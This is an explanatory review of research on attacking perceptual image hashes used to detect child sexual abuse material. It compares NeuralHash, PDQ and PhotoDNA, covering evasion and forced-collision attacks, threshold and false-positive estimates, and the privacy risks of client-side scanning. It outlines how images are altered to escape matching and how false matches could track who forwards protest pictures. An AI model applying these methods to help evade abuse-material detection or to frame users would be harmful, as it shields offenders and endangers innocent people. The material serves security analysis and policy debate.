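Jain and colleagues called changes of up to 0.10 imperceptible, which seems too strong. A change of 0.10 is about 26 of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, whereas the largest change to any colour value in the Darmstadt evasion attack averaged about one step. Smooth changes are harder to see than grainy ones of the same size, and the altered pictures in the paper are easy to recognise, but the researchers did not ask people whether they could tell the difference. This may hardly matter to an offender, who only needs the picture to show what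 it showed before.

### How much change a threshold forces

For pHash continuous, the study proves exactly how the threshold limits the attacker. This hash first shrinks the picture to 32 by 32 greyscale pixels, then multiplies them by a fixed matrix A to get its 64 numbers. The rows of A are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Multiplying by such a matrix can shorten a change or keep its length, but it can't make the change longer, so

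‖Aδ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖.

Moving the hash by a distance T therefore requires changing the small picture by at least T. At a threshold of 1.6, the change spread over 1,024 pixels must be at least 1.6 / 32 = 0.05 per pixel, or about 13 brightness steps. In the main experiment, the changes at this threshold ranged from 0.050 to 0.077. In a separate test on pictures that were already 32 by 32 pixels, the black-box attack stayed within twice the theoretical minimum 96% of the time, so a better attack could improve on it only modestly.

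If an operator raises this threshold from 0.6 to 1.6, the attacker's minimum change grows in proportion, by a factor of 2.7. The number of innocent pictures that the system flags each day grows much faster, by a factor of 29, from 23 million to 665 million according to the estimates in the published paper.

### From a threshold to a billion flagged pictures

The abstract of Jain and colleagues warns that thresholds high enough to make the attack harder would probably require the system to flag more than one billion images a day. The calculation itself is short:

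false flags per day = pictures sent per day × share that is legal × false positive rate.

For PDQ at a threshold of 90, this gives 4.5 billion × 0.9999 × 0.36, or about 1.6 billion. The result rests on these assumptions:

- WhatsApp users send 4.5 billion pictures a day. WhatsApp published this figure in July 2017, when it had a billion daily users, as Business Standard reported.
- One picture in 10,000 is illegal. This hardly affects the result, and the paper's estimates are the same for one in ten million.
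- The list has 100,000 images.
- ImageNet photos without faces are a fair substitute both for the images on the list and for the pictures people send.
- The system checks every picture, and a single match is enough to flag it.
- The operator uses the loosest of the four thresholds.

The last assumption matters most. Even at the loosest threshold, the estimate exceeds a billion for only three of the five hashes: 3.3 billion for pHash, 1.6 billion for PDQ and 1.1 billion for aHash. It is 798 million for dHash and 665 million for pHash continuous. Jain and colleagues wrote that the two loosest thresholds would probably produce too many false positives in practice, and that they had included them to make the attack harder. The estimates above a billion therefore apply to a setting that an operator might consider as a defence, and at which the attack still worked, rather than to any system that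 someone proposed.

At stricter thresholds, the published estimates of false positives were too high because ImageNet contains duplicates, which reviewers noticed when they checked the study's code and data. If one copy of a photo was on the list and another was among the supposedly unrelated photos, Jain and colleagues counted the correct match as a false positive. They later removed 8,526 duplicate images and revised the paper. The table shows how this changed the estimates for PDQ.

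| PDQ threshold | False flags a day, as published | After removal of duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 5 million | no longer reported |
| 70 bits | 7 million | 1 million |
| 85 bits | 135 million | 130 million |
| 90 bits | 1.6 billion | 1.6 billion |

The published version claimed more than four million false flags a day even at the strictest thresholds. Most of these were duplicates, and the revised version describes the false positive rates at those thresholds as close to or equal to zero. The estimates at the loosest threshold hardly changed. Loosening the threshold from 70 to 90 bits therefore increases false flags by a factor of about 1,600, which is more than the published version suggested.

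### Why the false flags rise so steeply

An independent study, *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022), helps explain the jump. It compared about 50 million random pairs from a collection of a million Flickr photos. PDQ hashes of different photos differed in 128 of 256 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 8.2 bits. This is close to the ideal of 256 fair coin tosses, which would have a standard deviation of 8.0.

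A threshold of 90 bits is 38 bits below this average, or a little over 4.5 standard deviations. On a bell curve, two or three pairs in a million are at least this close. With 100,000 images on the list, an innocent photo would have 0.2 to 0.3 accidental matches on average, and the system would flag about 18 to 26% of all photos. Jain and colleagues measured about 36% on other photos, which is close enough to make their figure at this threshold believable.

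At 70 bits, the same calculation predicts fewer than a thousand false flags a day, compared with the million in the revised paper. The bell curve gives too low a number because it treats photos as unrelated. Real photos can share a composition or a plain background, and some that do have much closer hashes than chance would produce. Most false matches at loose thresholds are chance similarities between hashes, but at strict thresholds they depend on what the photos show.

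The false positive rate also depends on the length of the list. Jain and colleagues noted that the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had reported a database of 47.2 million entries, 472 times as many as in their test. At 70 bits, a threshold they considered typical, about 0.02% of innocent photos matched something on the shorter list. If accidental matches increase in proportion to the list, the longer one would flag about 10% of innocent photos, or some 450 million a day. This is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that a threshold can't be called safe without stating the size of the list.

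### Ordinary edits need much less tolerance

Exact matching also has a drawback, because it misses many copies that have had only benign edits. McKeown and Buchanan applied such edits to 250,000 of the Flickr photos and recorded how many kept exactly the same NeuralHash code, which the Darmstadt averages could not show. The share was 73.6% after enlargement by half, 49.2% after strong JPEG compression, and only 1.2% after cropping 5% from each side. Their cropped photos had no black frames, unlike those in the Darmstadt study, so this is a fairer test of Apple's promise that a slightly cropped copy would have the same hash. The promise does not hold for a crop of this size.

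Yet cropping changed only 5.8 of the 96 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so a threshold of 12 bits would have caught the large majority of the cropped copies. Different photos differed in about 48 bits, with a standard deviation of 5.8. If those differences follow a bell curve, a threshold of 12 would flag roughly one innocent photo in 20,000 when checked against a list of 100,000. The true rate is probably higher, for the reason the PDQ figures show. Even so, a range of thresholds would catch most cropped copies and still separate different pictures reasonably well.

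A moderate threshold is useful against ordinary edits but gives little protection against attackers. A benign edit changes only a few bits of the hash, while an attacker keeps altering the image until the hash passes the threshold, wherever the operator sets it. In the Darmstadt study, the evasion attack changed half of NeuralHash's bits in every image, four times the 12 bits needed to tolerate cropping.

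### Could the operator list the altered copies?

An operator who learns of the attack could run it on every listed image and add the resulting hashes to the list. If the attack always altered an image in the same way, one extra entry per image would defeat it. Jain and colleagues therefore required repeated attacks on an image to produce varied and unpredictable hashes, which studies of adversarial examples normally don't require. They achieved this by starting each search from a different random change and allowing somewhat larger changes.

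To test this, they altered each of 100 images 50 times and compared the resulting hashes. The hashes of two versions of the same image typically differed by about as much as the threshold. The researchers took this as strong evidence that listing altered copies would not work.

The evidence is weaker than that, because two versions match if their distance is at or below the threshold. When distances are close to the threshold, a listed version may well match some of the others. If the attack flipped 71 of PDQ's 256 bits at random, two versions would differ in about 103 bits on average, far above a threshold of 70. Distances near the threshold suggest that different runs tend to flip some of the same bits. The comparison of pairs doesn't show what share of new versions match at least one of the 50 known ones, which is the figure that would settle the question.

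Listing altered copies would also increase false flags. With 50 extra entries for every image, a list of 100,000 would grow to 5.1 million. If the new entries produce accidental matches as often as the old ones, PDQ's false flags at a threshold of 70 would rise from about one million a day to about 50 million. This would happen even if the extra entries caught most of the altered pictures.

### Counting matches, and using longer hashes

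Jain and colleagues also considered systems that, like Apple's, act only after a certain number of matches. In their simple model, two people each send 1,000 pictures. One sends only legal pictures, while the other includes 100 illegal ones, all altered by the attack. The number of flagged pictures follows a binomial distribution for the first person and is the sum of two binomial variables for the second. The two people are statistically indistinguishable if the system flags altered pictures exactly as often as legal ones.

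At a threshold of 85 bits, PDQ had a false positive rate of about 3%, so each person would have about 30 flagged pictures. At 70 bits, with duplicates removed, each would have 0.2 on average. Requiring a minimum number of matches can protect innocent people from accidental flags, but it can't reveal an offender whose pictures match no more often than anyone else's. The model assumes the offender alters every illegal picture. Someone who forgot to alter 30 of them would still stand out at the stricter threshold.

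The model also explains an oddity in the success rate. At very loose thresholds, an altered image may stop matching its original but match another listed image by accident. According to the revised paper, with 500,000 listed images and the loosest threshold, only about 3% of altered images escaped pHash altogether, and 23% escaped PDQ. The published version gives almost the same percentages but describes them as the share the system would still flag. That can't be right, because pHash flagged 73% of unrelated photos with a list only a fifth as long. The system catches most altered images under these conditions only because it flags nearly every image.

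A longer hash is more promising because the distances between unrelated images cluster more tightly around half the bits, which leaves room for a looser threshold. McKeown and Buchanan found a standard deviation of 6.5% of the bits for the 64-bit pHash and 3.2% for the 256-bit PDQ. PDQ at a threshold of 70 tolerates differences in 27% of the bits and produces about a million false flags a day in the revised estimates. pHash at a threshold of 10 tolerates differences in only 16% of the bits and produces over 100 million.

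However, the extra bits have to be fairly independent. NeuralHash has 96 bits, but its standard deviation was 6.0%, which is what about 69 independent bits would give.

Jain and colleagues agreed that longer hashes would probably reduce false positives and make their attack harder. But they objected that a longer hash reveals more about the picture, and that the attack worked well at loose thresholds anyway. The PDQ results support both sides, since PDQ seemed to require the most visible changes to images of the five hashes, but the attack never failed on it.

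### The same attack on a competition winner

Deep hashes might have done better, because a network can learn which changes to ignore. In the blog post from Imperial College London, Avril Wong, Jain, Crețu and de Montjoye tried the attack on the model Shuhei Yokoo had used to win Facebook's 2021 Image Similarity Challenge. Entrants had to identify edited copies of pictures from a collection of a million. According to *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (2022), software edited about 60% of the test pictures and people edited the rest by hand. The model was unusually well prepared for edits, even extreme ones, because Yokoo had trained it on pictures edited so drastically that they were barely recognisable (*Contrastive Learning with Large Memory Bank and Negative Embedding Subtraction*, 2021).

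The model describes each picture with 256 numbers. The Imperial group attacked these numbers directly and also attacked a 256-bit hash, which they computed from the numbers the way NeuralHash computes its bits. They succeeded with all 100 pictures they tried. At the strictest threshold, 73% of the attacks on the 256-bit hash needed a change of 0.1 or less, compared with 43% at the loosest.

The looser threshold made the attacker alter the pictures more, and over half of them needed a change that a viewer might well notice. But training the model to tolerate heavy edits did not stop a deliberate attack at any threshold. This fits the Darmstadt finding that tolerance of ordinary edits and resistance to attack are separate properties.

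In the blog post, the group estimates 45 million, 450 million and 900 million false flags a day at its three thresholds. It chose the thresholds so that 1%, 10% and 20% of unrelated pictures would match an image in a list of a million, then multiplied these percentages by WhatsApp's daily traffic. The totals imply 4.5 billion pictures a day, which is the 2017 figure again. Any other hash with thresholds chosen this way would give the same totals.

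The group described a 1% false positive rate as typical of what operators would probably use. That is hard to believe. Apple assumed one false match in a million photos, a rate 10,000 times lower. If one picture in 10,000 is illegal, WhatsApp would carry 450,000 illegal pictures a day. A system that caught all of them at a 1% false positive rate would still be wrong about 99 of every 100 pictures it flagged.

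Douze and colleagues explain why platforms avoid looser matching thresholds. In one example, a system finds 6,000 real copies and makes 1,500 false matches, so 80% of its reports are correct. With a list ten times as long, it finds the same 6,000 copies but makes 15,000 false matches, and only 29% of its reports are correct. Large services therefore act only on matches they are very confident about, and accept that they will miss many copies.

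So a real operator would probably choose a stricter threshold than any of the three. This makes the 45 million a poor forecast, but it strengthens the finding about evasion, because evading a stricter threshold requires an even smaller change to the image.

### Do the test photos resemble what people send?

All these daily totals apply error rates from research collections to private messages. Jain and colleagues argued that their rates would carry over to other and larger collections, because the distances between hashes were similar in ImageNet and in Stanford Dogs, a set of dog photos. This is a weak test because the pictures in Stanford Dogs come from ImageNet.

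Both studies also left out much of what people photograph and share. The Imperial group removed faces from ImageNet for privacy reasons. The challenge collection consists mostly of Flickr photos without identifiable people and a smaller number of video frames of paid actors, and Douze and colleagues acknowledge that it has far fewer images of text than social media. Omitting faces is a serious gap in testing a deep hash, because NeuralHash confused portraits much more often than other photos in the KU Leuven tests.

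Screenshots could cause even more false matches, because they surround different pictures with the same buttons and bars. McKeown and Buchanan tested the effect of such shared material by putting the same black frame around unrelated photos. The average distance between pHash codes fell from 49% to 43% of the bits, and the spread increased. If the distances follow a bell curve, a threshold of 10 bits and a list of 100,000 images would flag a few per cent of the unframed photos but practically all of the framed ones. This is an extreme case, because the listed images would need to have the frame too. The frame hardly affected NeuralHash.

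Private messages also contain many copies of the same picture. Douze and colleagues point out that each original in their collection has only one edited version, whereas real uploads can go viral. If a popular meme happened to match a listed image, the system would flag it every time someone forwarded it, and this one false match could make the daily total jump.

These gaps affect some estimates more than others. At the loosest thresholds, the false positive rates depend mainly on the number of available codes and the length of the list, and the Flickr and ImageNet results roughly agree. The warning that such thresholds would flag at least hundreds of millions of pictures a day is therefore fairly safe. At the thresholds an operator might really use, false positives come from pictures that happen to look alike, and ImageNet is a poor guide to how many such pictures people send.

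## Attacks without the model's parameters, and a study that disputes them

The Darmstadt attacks relied on the extracted network. If attacks mostly fail without the network, an operator could gain a lot by keeping its hash secret. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye evaded five hashes by observing only their output, but a later study from Binghamton University disputes that such attacks work under realistic limits.

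### What happens to the hash when two pictures blend

Bhatia and Meng, both at MIT, looked for a regularity in NeuralHash that an outsider could exploit. They blended pairs of pictures pixel by pixel. If x₁ and x₂ are the two pictures and α is the share of the first, the blend is

I_α = α·x₁ + (1 − α)·x₂.

They raised α gradually from 0 to 1 and compared the hash of each blend with the hashes of both originals. Agreement with the first picture rose steadily as its share increased, while agreement with the second fell. This pattern held on average over many pairs from ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten kinds of object. In their view, a blend that looks like neither picture should instead have a random-looking hash, which would agree with each original in about 50% of the bits, and agreement should jump to 100% only when the blend becomes indistinguishable from one of them.

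Bhatia and Meng call this approximate linearity. A function is linear in this sense if its output for a blend is the same blend of its outputs for the two originals. Hash bits are always 0 or 1, so they can't be linear in this way, but the 96 numbers whose signs determine the bits could be approximately linear, which would produce the observed pattern.

For example, in the toy hash with two features and three planes, photo A has the features (0.9, 0.2) and the hash 111. Suppose photo B has the features (−0.3, 0.6) and the hash 010, and that the features blend in the same proportions as the pixels.

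| Share of photo A in the blend | Results for the three planes | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 | 111 |
| 75% | 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 | 111 |
| 50% | 0.3, 0.4, −0.1 | 110 |
| 20% | −0.06, 0.52, −0.58 | 010 |
| 0% | −0.3, 0.6, −0.9 | 010 |

The middle bit is 1 for both photos and never changes. The other two bits differ between the photos, and each changes once on the way from A to B. In a perfectly linear 96-bit hash, two unrelated pictures would share about 48 bits, and those would stay the same in every blend. The other 48 would change one after another, so a half-and-half blend would match each original in about 75% of the bits.

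An outsider who knows only the hashes of two pictures can therefore predict that most of the bits they share will stay the same in the hash of their blend, and that the rest will change gradually from one hash's values to the other's. The outsider can't tell which bit will change first, because that depends on numbers the hash doesn't reveal.

Bhatia and Meng judged NeuralHash against an ideal that no fixed hash could meet, because it requires any two images that look alike to have the same hash. One of their examples blends a French horn into a church. With enough intermediate images, each step is too small to see. If every two neighbouring images shared a hash, the horn and the church would share it too, so any hash that tells them apart must change somewhere between two images that look alike. The real weakness of NeuralHash is that its hash changes all along the path, including very close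 to the original picture.

### Evasion and near-collisions by blending

For evasion, Bhatia and Meng mixed a little of an unrelated picture into the one they wanted to hide, looking for the blend that changed the hash while keeping as much of the original as possible. The two pictures' hashes should differ in about 48 bits, so the first bit should change early in the blending. The attack changed the hash for all 10,000 pairs they tried, with a mean SSIM of 0.981. In a few cases a poor choice of second picture pushed the SSIM below 0.7, so the 100% success rate seems to count every changed hash, however the picture looked.

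The comparable white-box attack in the Darmstadt study reached an SSIM of 0.9999. An attacker without the network therefore loses some picture quality but can still evade exact matching. A looser threshold would hinder the attacker more. If the system accepted up to 12 differing bits, roughly what NeuralHash needs to tolerate cropping, the attacker would have to change 13 of the 48. In a linear hash, this would take more than a quarter of the other picture, enough to look like a double exposure. The Darmstadt attack changed half of all bits without such damage.

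Forced collisions were much harder. Bhatia and Meng used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates so far, to search for blends of up to 250 pictures that matched a chosen hash. Linearity helps this search because a small change to a blend changes only a few bits, so the algorithm can approach the target gradually. But they found no exact match for any of 150 target hashes. On average, the best blend matched about 80% of its target's bits, leaving about 19 of 96 wrong.

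They describe this as six standard deviations above the 50% expected by chance. That comparison overstates the attack's success, because the search examined about 1,100 blends per target and kept the best. The best of 1,100 random hashes would agree with the target in about two thirds of the bits, leaving 32 wrong. The attack clearly did better than that, with 19 wrong bits, but the Darmstadt attack started with about that many in its illustrated examples and then used the network to correct them.

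Bhatia and Meng also used linearity to guess from a hash alone which of the ten ImageNette classes a picture belonged to, and did better than chance. They proposed adding a cryptographic step at the end of the hash computation to stop this information leak and the near-collisions, but acknowledged that it would not help against evasion.

### Search services with undisclosed hashes

Unlike Bhatia and Meng, who could read the hash of every blend, Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021) at the University of Illinois tested services that reveal no hash. *It's Not What It Looks Like* covers the reverse image search services of TinEye, Google, Bing and Yandex, which take a picture and return web pages that contain copies of it.

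Because the researchers couldn't see the services' hashes, they altered pictures to fool a public hash on their own computers and hoped that the changes would fool the services too. Their attack looks for the altered image x_a that minimises

D(x_a, x_o) + c·f(x_a, x_o),

where x_o is the original, D is the visible difference as estimated by a neural network meant to mimic human perception, f is the similarity of the two hashes, and c sets the balance between them.

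Laboratory tests suggested that this could work. Four other hashes missed between 32% and 66% of pictures altered to fool pHash. A version of the attack designed to carry over to unknown hashes raised this to between 72% and 84%. Combining hashes did not help either, since pictures altered against five hashes at once escaped a search system that used all five.

For the main live test, they used 50 face photos of a kind that websites had already copied widely. The table shows how many photos had a true copy among the first ten results. The last column counts losses only among photos that the service found before the alteration.

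| Service | Originals found, of 50 | Altered photos found, of 50 | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinEye | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Google | 48 | 18 | 63% |
| Bing | 17 | 0 | 100% |
| Yandex | 43 | 29 | 33% |

Hao and colleagues report a success rate of 100% for both TinEye and Bing, but the Bing result is much weaker evidence. Bing failed to find 33 of the 50 photos even unaltered, so the attack could make a difference for only the other 17.

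The changes also had to be fairly strong. In an earlier trial with five photos and weaker changes, Google still found at least four of the five for every variant of the attack. The researchers then strengthened the changes for the larger test. The altered photos also contained an ordinary edit, which may account for some of the effect.

A search service differs from a blocklist because it ranks its results, may use methods other than a perceptual hash, and often has many copies of a popular picture to match. A photo that drops out of the first ten results may still match something further down. Even so, the test shows that an attacker can sometimes defeat a matching system without seeing its hash or adjusting the picture to its responses.

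### Collisions found by hashing photos in bulk

An attacker who can run a hash could also compute it for many unaltered photos until two match. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel present the NeuralHash collisions they found among celebrity portraits as a black-box attack of this kind.

If k-bit codes are evenly spread, the first match should appear after about 2^(k/2) photos, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of photos. For 96 bits, this is 2^48 photos, or about 280 trillion. Among the portraits, the first match came after about 2^16 photos. In an earlier version of the work, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2024) concluded that NeuralHash offers the security of a 32-bit hash for realistic images.

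In hashes of faces, many bits are biased towards 0 or 1, but this explains only a small part of the shortfall. If the bits had the same biases but were independent, finding the first match would still take about 2^43.5 photos. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from correlations between bits. For faces, 14% of all pairs of bits agreed in fewer than 40% or more than 60% of photos, compared with 0.2% for photos without people.

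This attack doesn't let anyone choose which hash to match. The 12 collisions mean that two different portraits match about once in 1.7 billion comparisons. Someone with the hashes of 100,000 similar portraits would have to try about 17,000 new portraits to match any of them, which is a modest effort but requires having those hashes.

The two researchers also estimate that if a system hashed 100 million portraits, about 5.5% of them would falsely match at least one other. This figure counts matches among the 100 million portraits, whereas Apple's system would have compared each photo only with its list. At the same collision rate, a list of 100,000 portraits would falsely match about one portrait in 17,000.

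Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel repeated the test with PhotoDNA, which accepts near-matches. At the stricter of two thresholds that earlier researchers had recommended, one pair of different faces matched, out of about 20 billion pairs. At the looser threshold, 32 pairs matched, or one in 640 million. PhotoDNA's co-developer, Hany Farid, is the source of the usual claim that it produces at most one false positive in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider that claim wrong by many orders of magnitude.

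Whether the two researchers are right depends on whether the claim refers to single comparisons or to images checked against a long list. The result at the stricter threshold, which rests on one pair, is fairly close to the claim for single comparisons, but the gap is very large for images. Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid worded their original requirement in terms of images, which supports the researchers' reading.

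### The case that these hashes are robust

In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) found instead that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash have "significant robustness" to black-box attacks. They said earlier researchers had criticised these hashes unfairly by ignoring the limits real attackers face. An attacker who can alter a picture without limit can always change its hash, so success under those conditions is weak evidence against the hash.

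The Binghamton team, which presented its study at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, therefore set three limits:

- The change to the picture had to stay below 0.1 on the scale that the Imperial group used.
- The attacker could compute at most 5,000 hashes per picture.
- Evasion required at least 30% of the hash bits to change, and a forced collision had to come within 10% of the target.

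The last limit is based on measurements by McKeown and Buchanan. The hashes of most pairs of different pictures differed in more than 30% of their bits, while many ordinary edits changed fewer than 10%.

Madden and colleagues tried six attacks on 100 ImageNet photos, using a newer version of NeuralHash than the one extracted in 2021. None of the attacks forced a collision on any of the three hashes. The table shows the evasion success rate of the best of the six attacks in each case.

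| Hash | At least 10% of bits changed | At least 20% | At least 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| NeuralHash | 99% | 77% | 28% |
| PDQ | 64% | 10% | 1% |

These results support the claim about forced collisions within 5,000 attempts, and show that PDQ resists evasion well under the same limits. They don't support calling PhotoDNA robust to evasion, because the best attack succeeded on 92% of the photos by the researchers' strict definition. In their appendix, the researchers limit the claim about evasion to "some" hashes, and name PDQ and NeuralHash.

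### Does random variation protect a hash?

Madden and colleagues attribute part of the resistance to random variation in the hashes. An attacker without the network has to learn from how the hash changes when slight noise is added, as in the Imperial attack. Noise that is too faint changes no bits, so the attacker learns nothing, while stronger noise changes some bits for reasons unrelated to the direction the attacker wants to find.

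To estimate a slope, the attacker divides each response by the size of the noise, β, which also magnifies the random part of the response. If the random part has a standard deviation of σ, its power in the estimate is σ²/β². Madden and colleagues take σ as about 0.1 and β as about 0.001, so this power is about 10,000. They conclude that the useful signal would be less than a ten-thousandth as strong as the random part, so the search would converge extremely slowly or not at all.

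The mechanism is plausible, but their value for σ seems far too high. It implies that noise of about a quarter of a brightness step typically changes around 10% of the hash's bits. Yet when the same team compressed 1,000 pictures, which alters them much more, almost none of the PDQ and NeuralHash codes changed by that much, and only 3% of the PhotoDNA codes did. The variation also isn't truly random, because the same picture always gets the same hash. An attacker can average over more attempts, so the effect makes an attack harder but not impossible.

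The team also proposed making the variation truly random by flipping some of the bits in every hash. With 10% of the bits flipped, the best evasion rate against PhotoDNA at the 30% level fell from 92% to 27%. But flipping bits also interferes with legitimate matches. With 30% of the bits flipped, the most the study tried, an unaltered picture would differ from its own list entry in about 77 of PDQ's 256 bits. That exceeds the threshold of 70 that Jain and colleagues considered typical, so the system would miss most exact copies. If the hash is computed on a phone, the owner might also be able to skip the random step.

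### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different budgets and definitions of success.

| Study and hash | Hashes computed per picture | What counts as evasion | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, PDQ | up to 8 million | more than 35% of bits changed, change to picture at most 0.10 | 73% |
| Madden and colleagues, PDQ | up to 5,000 | at least 30% of bits changed, change to picture below 0.10 | 1% |
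| Bhatia and Meng, NeuralHash | no stated limit | any bit changed | 100% |
| Madden and colleagues, NeuralHash | up to 5,000 | at least 30% of bits changed, change to picture below 0.10 | 28% |

For PDQ, both teams allowed about the same change to the picture, and the Imperial group's attack even had to change more bits of the hash. The teams used different search methods, but the most obvious difference is the number of attempts allowed, which according to Madden and colleagues was up to 1,600 times larger in the Imperial study. The results are therefore compatible, because PDQ can be hard to evade in 5,000 attempts and much easier to evade in several million.

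Whether 5,000 attempts is a realistic limit depends on where the hash runs. If it runs on the attacker's own device, no operator can count the attempts. Madden and colleagues acknowledge that slow copies of the hashing programs restricted how many attempts they could make. The original requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set for detecting CSAM allowed two milliseconds per image. At that speed, 5,000 hashes take ten seconds and eight million take less than four and a half hours.

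An attacker may not get 5,000 attempts against a company's servers, because the operator might notice thousands of nearly identical uploads. Neither study measured how well evasion works when the server reveals only whether it blocked the picture.

Requiring attacks to change 30% of the bits also makes the hashes look stronger, because an attacker only has to exceed the operator's matching threshold. If that threshold were 12 bits for NeuralHash, changing 13 bits, or 13.5%, would be enough. Madden and colleagues reported success rates of 99% for changing 10% of the bits and 77% for changing 20%, which suggests that most pictures would escape such a system within 5,000 attempts. PDQ does better, because a threshold of 70 bits is 27% of its length, and the best attack rarely changed that many.

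The team argues that an attacker must also avoid accidentally matching another listed image, and so would have to steer the hash towards a chosen value. This steering seems unnecessary, because accidental matches are rare at the strict thresholds an operator would probably use.

### Can a hash on the user's device stay secret?

Madden and colleagues tested only black-box attacks because companies keep the details of their hashes secret. Microsoft requires PhotoDNA's users to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Apple has changed NeuralHash since outsiders extracted it in 2021. One objection is that a user's device has to contain everything needed to compute the hash, so someone will eventually extract it. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say that client-side scanning makes secrecy impossible. They extracted NeuralHash's network and matrix from an iPhone running iOS 16.2, a later system than the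 one AsuharietYgvar had used.

Extraction can take time. The same two researchers reported that they could run the newer NeuralHash on Macs and read its hashes, but that nobody had yet reverse-engineered it. Until someone extracts the model, black-box attacks are the relevant test for such a hash, but a limit of 5,000 attempts is unrealistic because the owner of a Mac can compute as many hashes as they like.

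PhotoDNA runs mostly on companies' servers, but it did not stay secret either. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) published the first mathematical description of a function whose hashes are identical to PhotoDNA's on a large collection of test images. They report that attacks using this description take seconds or minutes on a laptop, with success rates at or near 100% for evasion and forced collisions. The paper is a preprint, but CyberInsider reported that Microsoft confirmed at least some of the attacks affect the version in use.

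Madden and colleagues had forced no collisions on PhotoDNA, but their best evasion attack had succeeded on 92% of the photos. The two studies used different limits, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that secrecy did little to prevent evasion of PhotoDNA and much more to prevent forced collisions. An operator who puts a hash on users' devices should expect to lose that protection and judge the hash by how well it withstands white-box attacks.

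## The Johns Hopkins study: false matches on PhotoDNA and PDQ

In *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) forced collisions on both PhotoDNA and PDQ. A year later, the Binghamton team forced none on either. Both results can be right, because Prokos and colleagues let their search run for hours and accepted almost 90 mismatched bits in a PDQ hash, while the Binghamton team allowed at most 25.

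Five of the seven authors worked at Johns Hopkins University, including Matthew Green, who criticized Apple's plan. The study examined PhotoDNA and PDQ, neither of which contains a neural network. If an attacker can fool both, NeuralHash's weakness can't come from its network alone.

### Hashes without a network

Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009, and Facebook published PDQ in 2019. Both hashes are hand-designed. More than 150 organisations use PhotoDNA, according to a 2023 European Commission report that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote.

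PhotoDNA measures how strongly the brightness changes in different parts of a shrunken greyscale picture. These changes mark the edges of objects, which mostly survive compression. PhotoDNA's hash is a list of 144 numbers between 0 and 255, whereas PDQ turns its wave patterns into 256 bits.

PDQ hashes can be compared by their Hamming distance. For PhotoDNA, Prokos and colleagues added up the differences between corresponding numbers:

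d(a, b) = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a₁₄₄ − b₁₄₄|.

If every number differs by 10, the distance is 1,440. The largest possible distance is 36,720. Microsoft has not published the distance measure or the threshold that services use, so the study assumes both.

The Darmstadt attacks on NeuralHash used pixel-by-pixel calculations known as gradients. These are easy to compute for a neural network because training requires the same calculation. Prokos and colleagues considered PhotoDNA and PDQ harder to attack because they found no usable gradients in either. They estimated the gradients instead from how each hash responded to random changes in the image, much as the Imperial group had done.

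The attacker starts with a harmless picture S and a listed hash D, and looks for the smallest change δ that satisfies

d(h(S + δ), D) < T,

where T is the matching threshold. The attacker has to know D but never needs to see the illegal image it came from.

### When a match decides what stays private

A company that scans pictures on its own servers already has access to everything its users upload, so an employee can review and dismiss a false match without seeing anything the company couldn't already see. Organisations such as NCMEC also require companies to keep the hash lists confidential, and the terms of Microsoft's cloud version of PhotoDNA restrict access even to the scan results. Prokos and colleagues accept that these precautions have limited the harm from forced collisions.

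This is a reasonable defence of server-side scanning. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, which studies the hash under normal conditions and not under attack, still calls such hashes an important tool against CSAM. But secret lists and human review do much less against evasion, because reviewers see only matches.

Under end-to-end encryption, the company is not supposed to see any pictures, but a scanning system lets it see those that match. A false match therefore exposes a picture that should have stayed private. Prokos and colleagues distinguish three designs, which also differ in what they reveal when nothing matches.

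| Design | Where the comparison happens | Risk even without a match |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on the device | On the user's phone, which stores the list | Someone may extract the list |
| Hashing on the device | On the company's server, which receives every hash | Hashes may reveal what private pictures show |
| Cryptographic matching, as Apple planned | Between phone and server, with both sides' data hidden | Much lower, if the protocol works as intended |

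Hiding the data cryptographically doesn't prevent false matches, because the protocol compares whatever hashes it receives. A forced collision counts as a match in all three designs.

The operator decides what happens after a match. Prokos and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which the phone sends the unencrypted picture to the company after a single match. By contrast, Apple planned to release only low-resolution copies, and only after 30 matches. A system that only blocked matching pictures would not have to reveal them to anyone, but a false match would block a lawful message. The researchers defended their assumption as a precaution, because existing server-side systems report matches for investigation without telling the user, and some encrypted services might be built to do the same.

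Supporters of such systems reply that reviewers would discard false matches before they reached the police. Prokos and colleagues object that end-to-end encryption is meant to keep pictures from the company too, so the review itself defeats the purpose of the encryption. They also point out that employees and intruders can misuse what a company can see. In 2019 the US government charged two former Twitter employees with acting as agents of Saudi Arabia, allegedly by spying on the kingdom's critics.

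The objection is convincing about privacy, but review is still useful because a reviewer who recognises a harmless picture can save its sender from a false accusation.

### Making a political picture match

In the study's most troubling scenario, a government uses false matches to find out who is circulating lawful protest pictures on an encrypted service. It could alter one of these pictures so that its hash matches an entry on the list of illegal images, then post it anonymously where opponents will find it. The altered picture looks like any other protest picture. Whenever someone forwards it through the service, the system reports a match, and the government learns who sent it and when.

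For this to work, the government needs a listed hash, an audience willing to forward the picture, and access to the reports. Access to the reports is the hardest of these for an outsider to get. Prokos and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be the service provider, an intruder or employee with access to its systems, or someone with partial control over an organisation that receives the reports.

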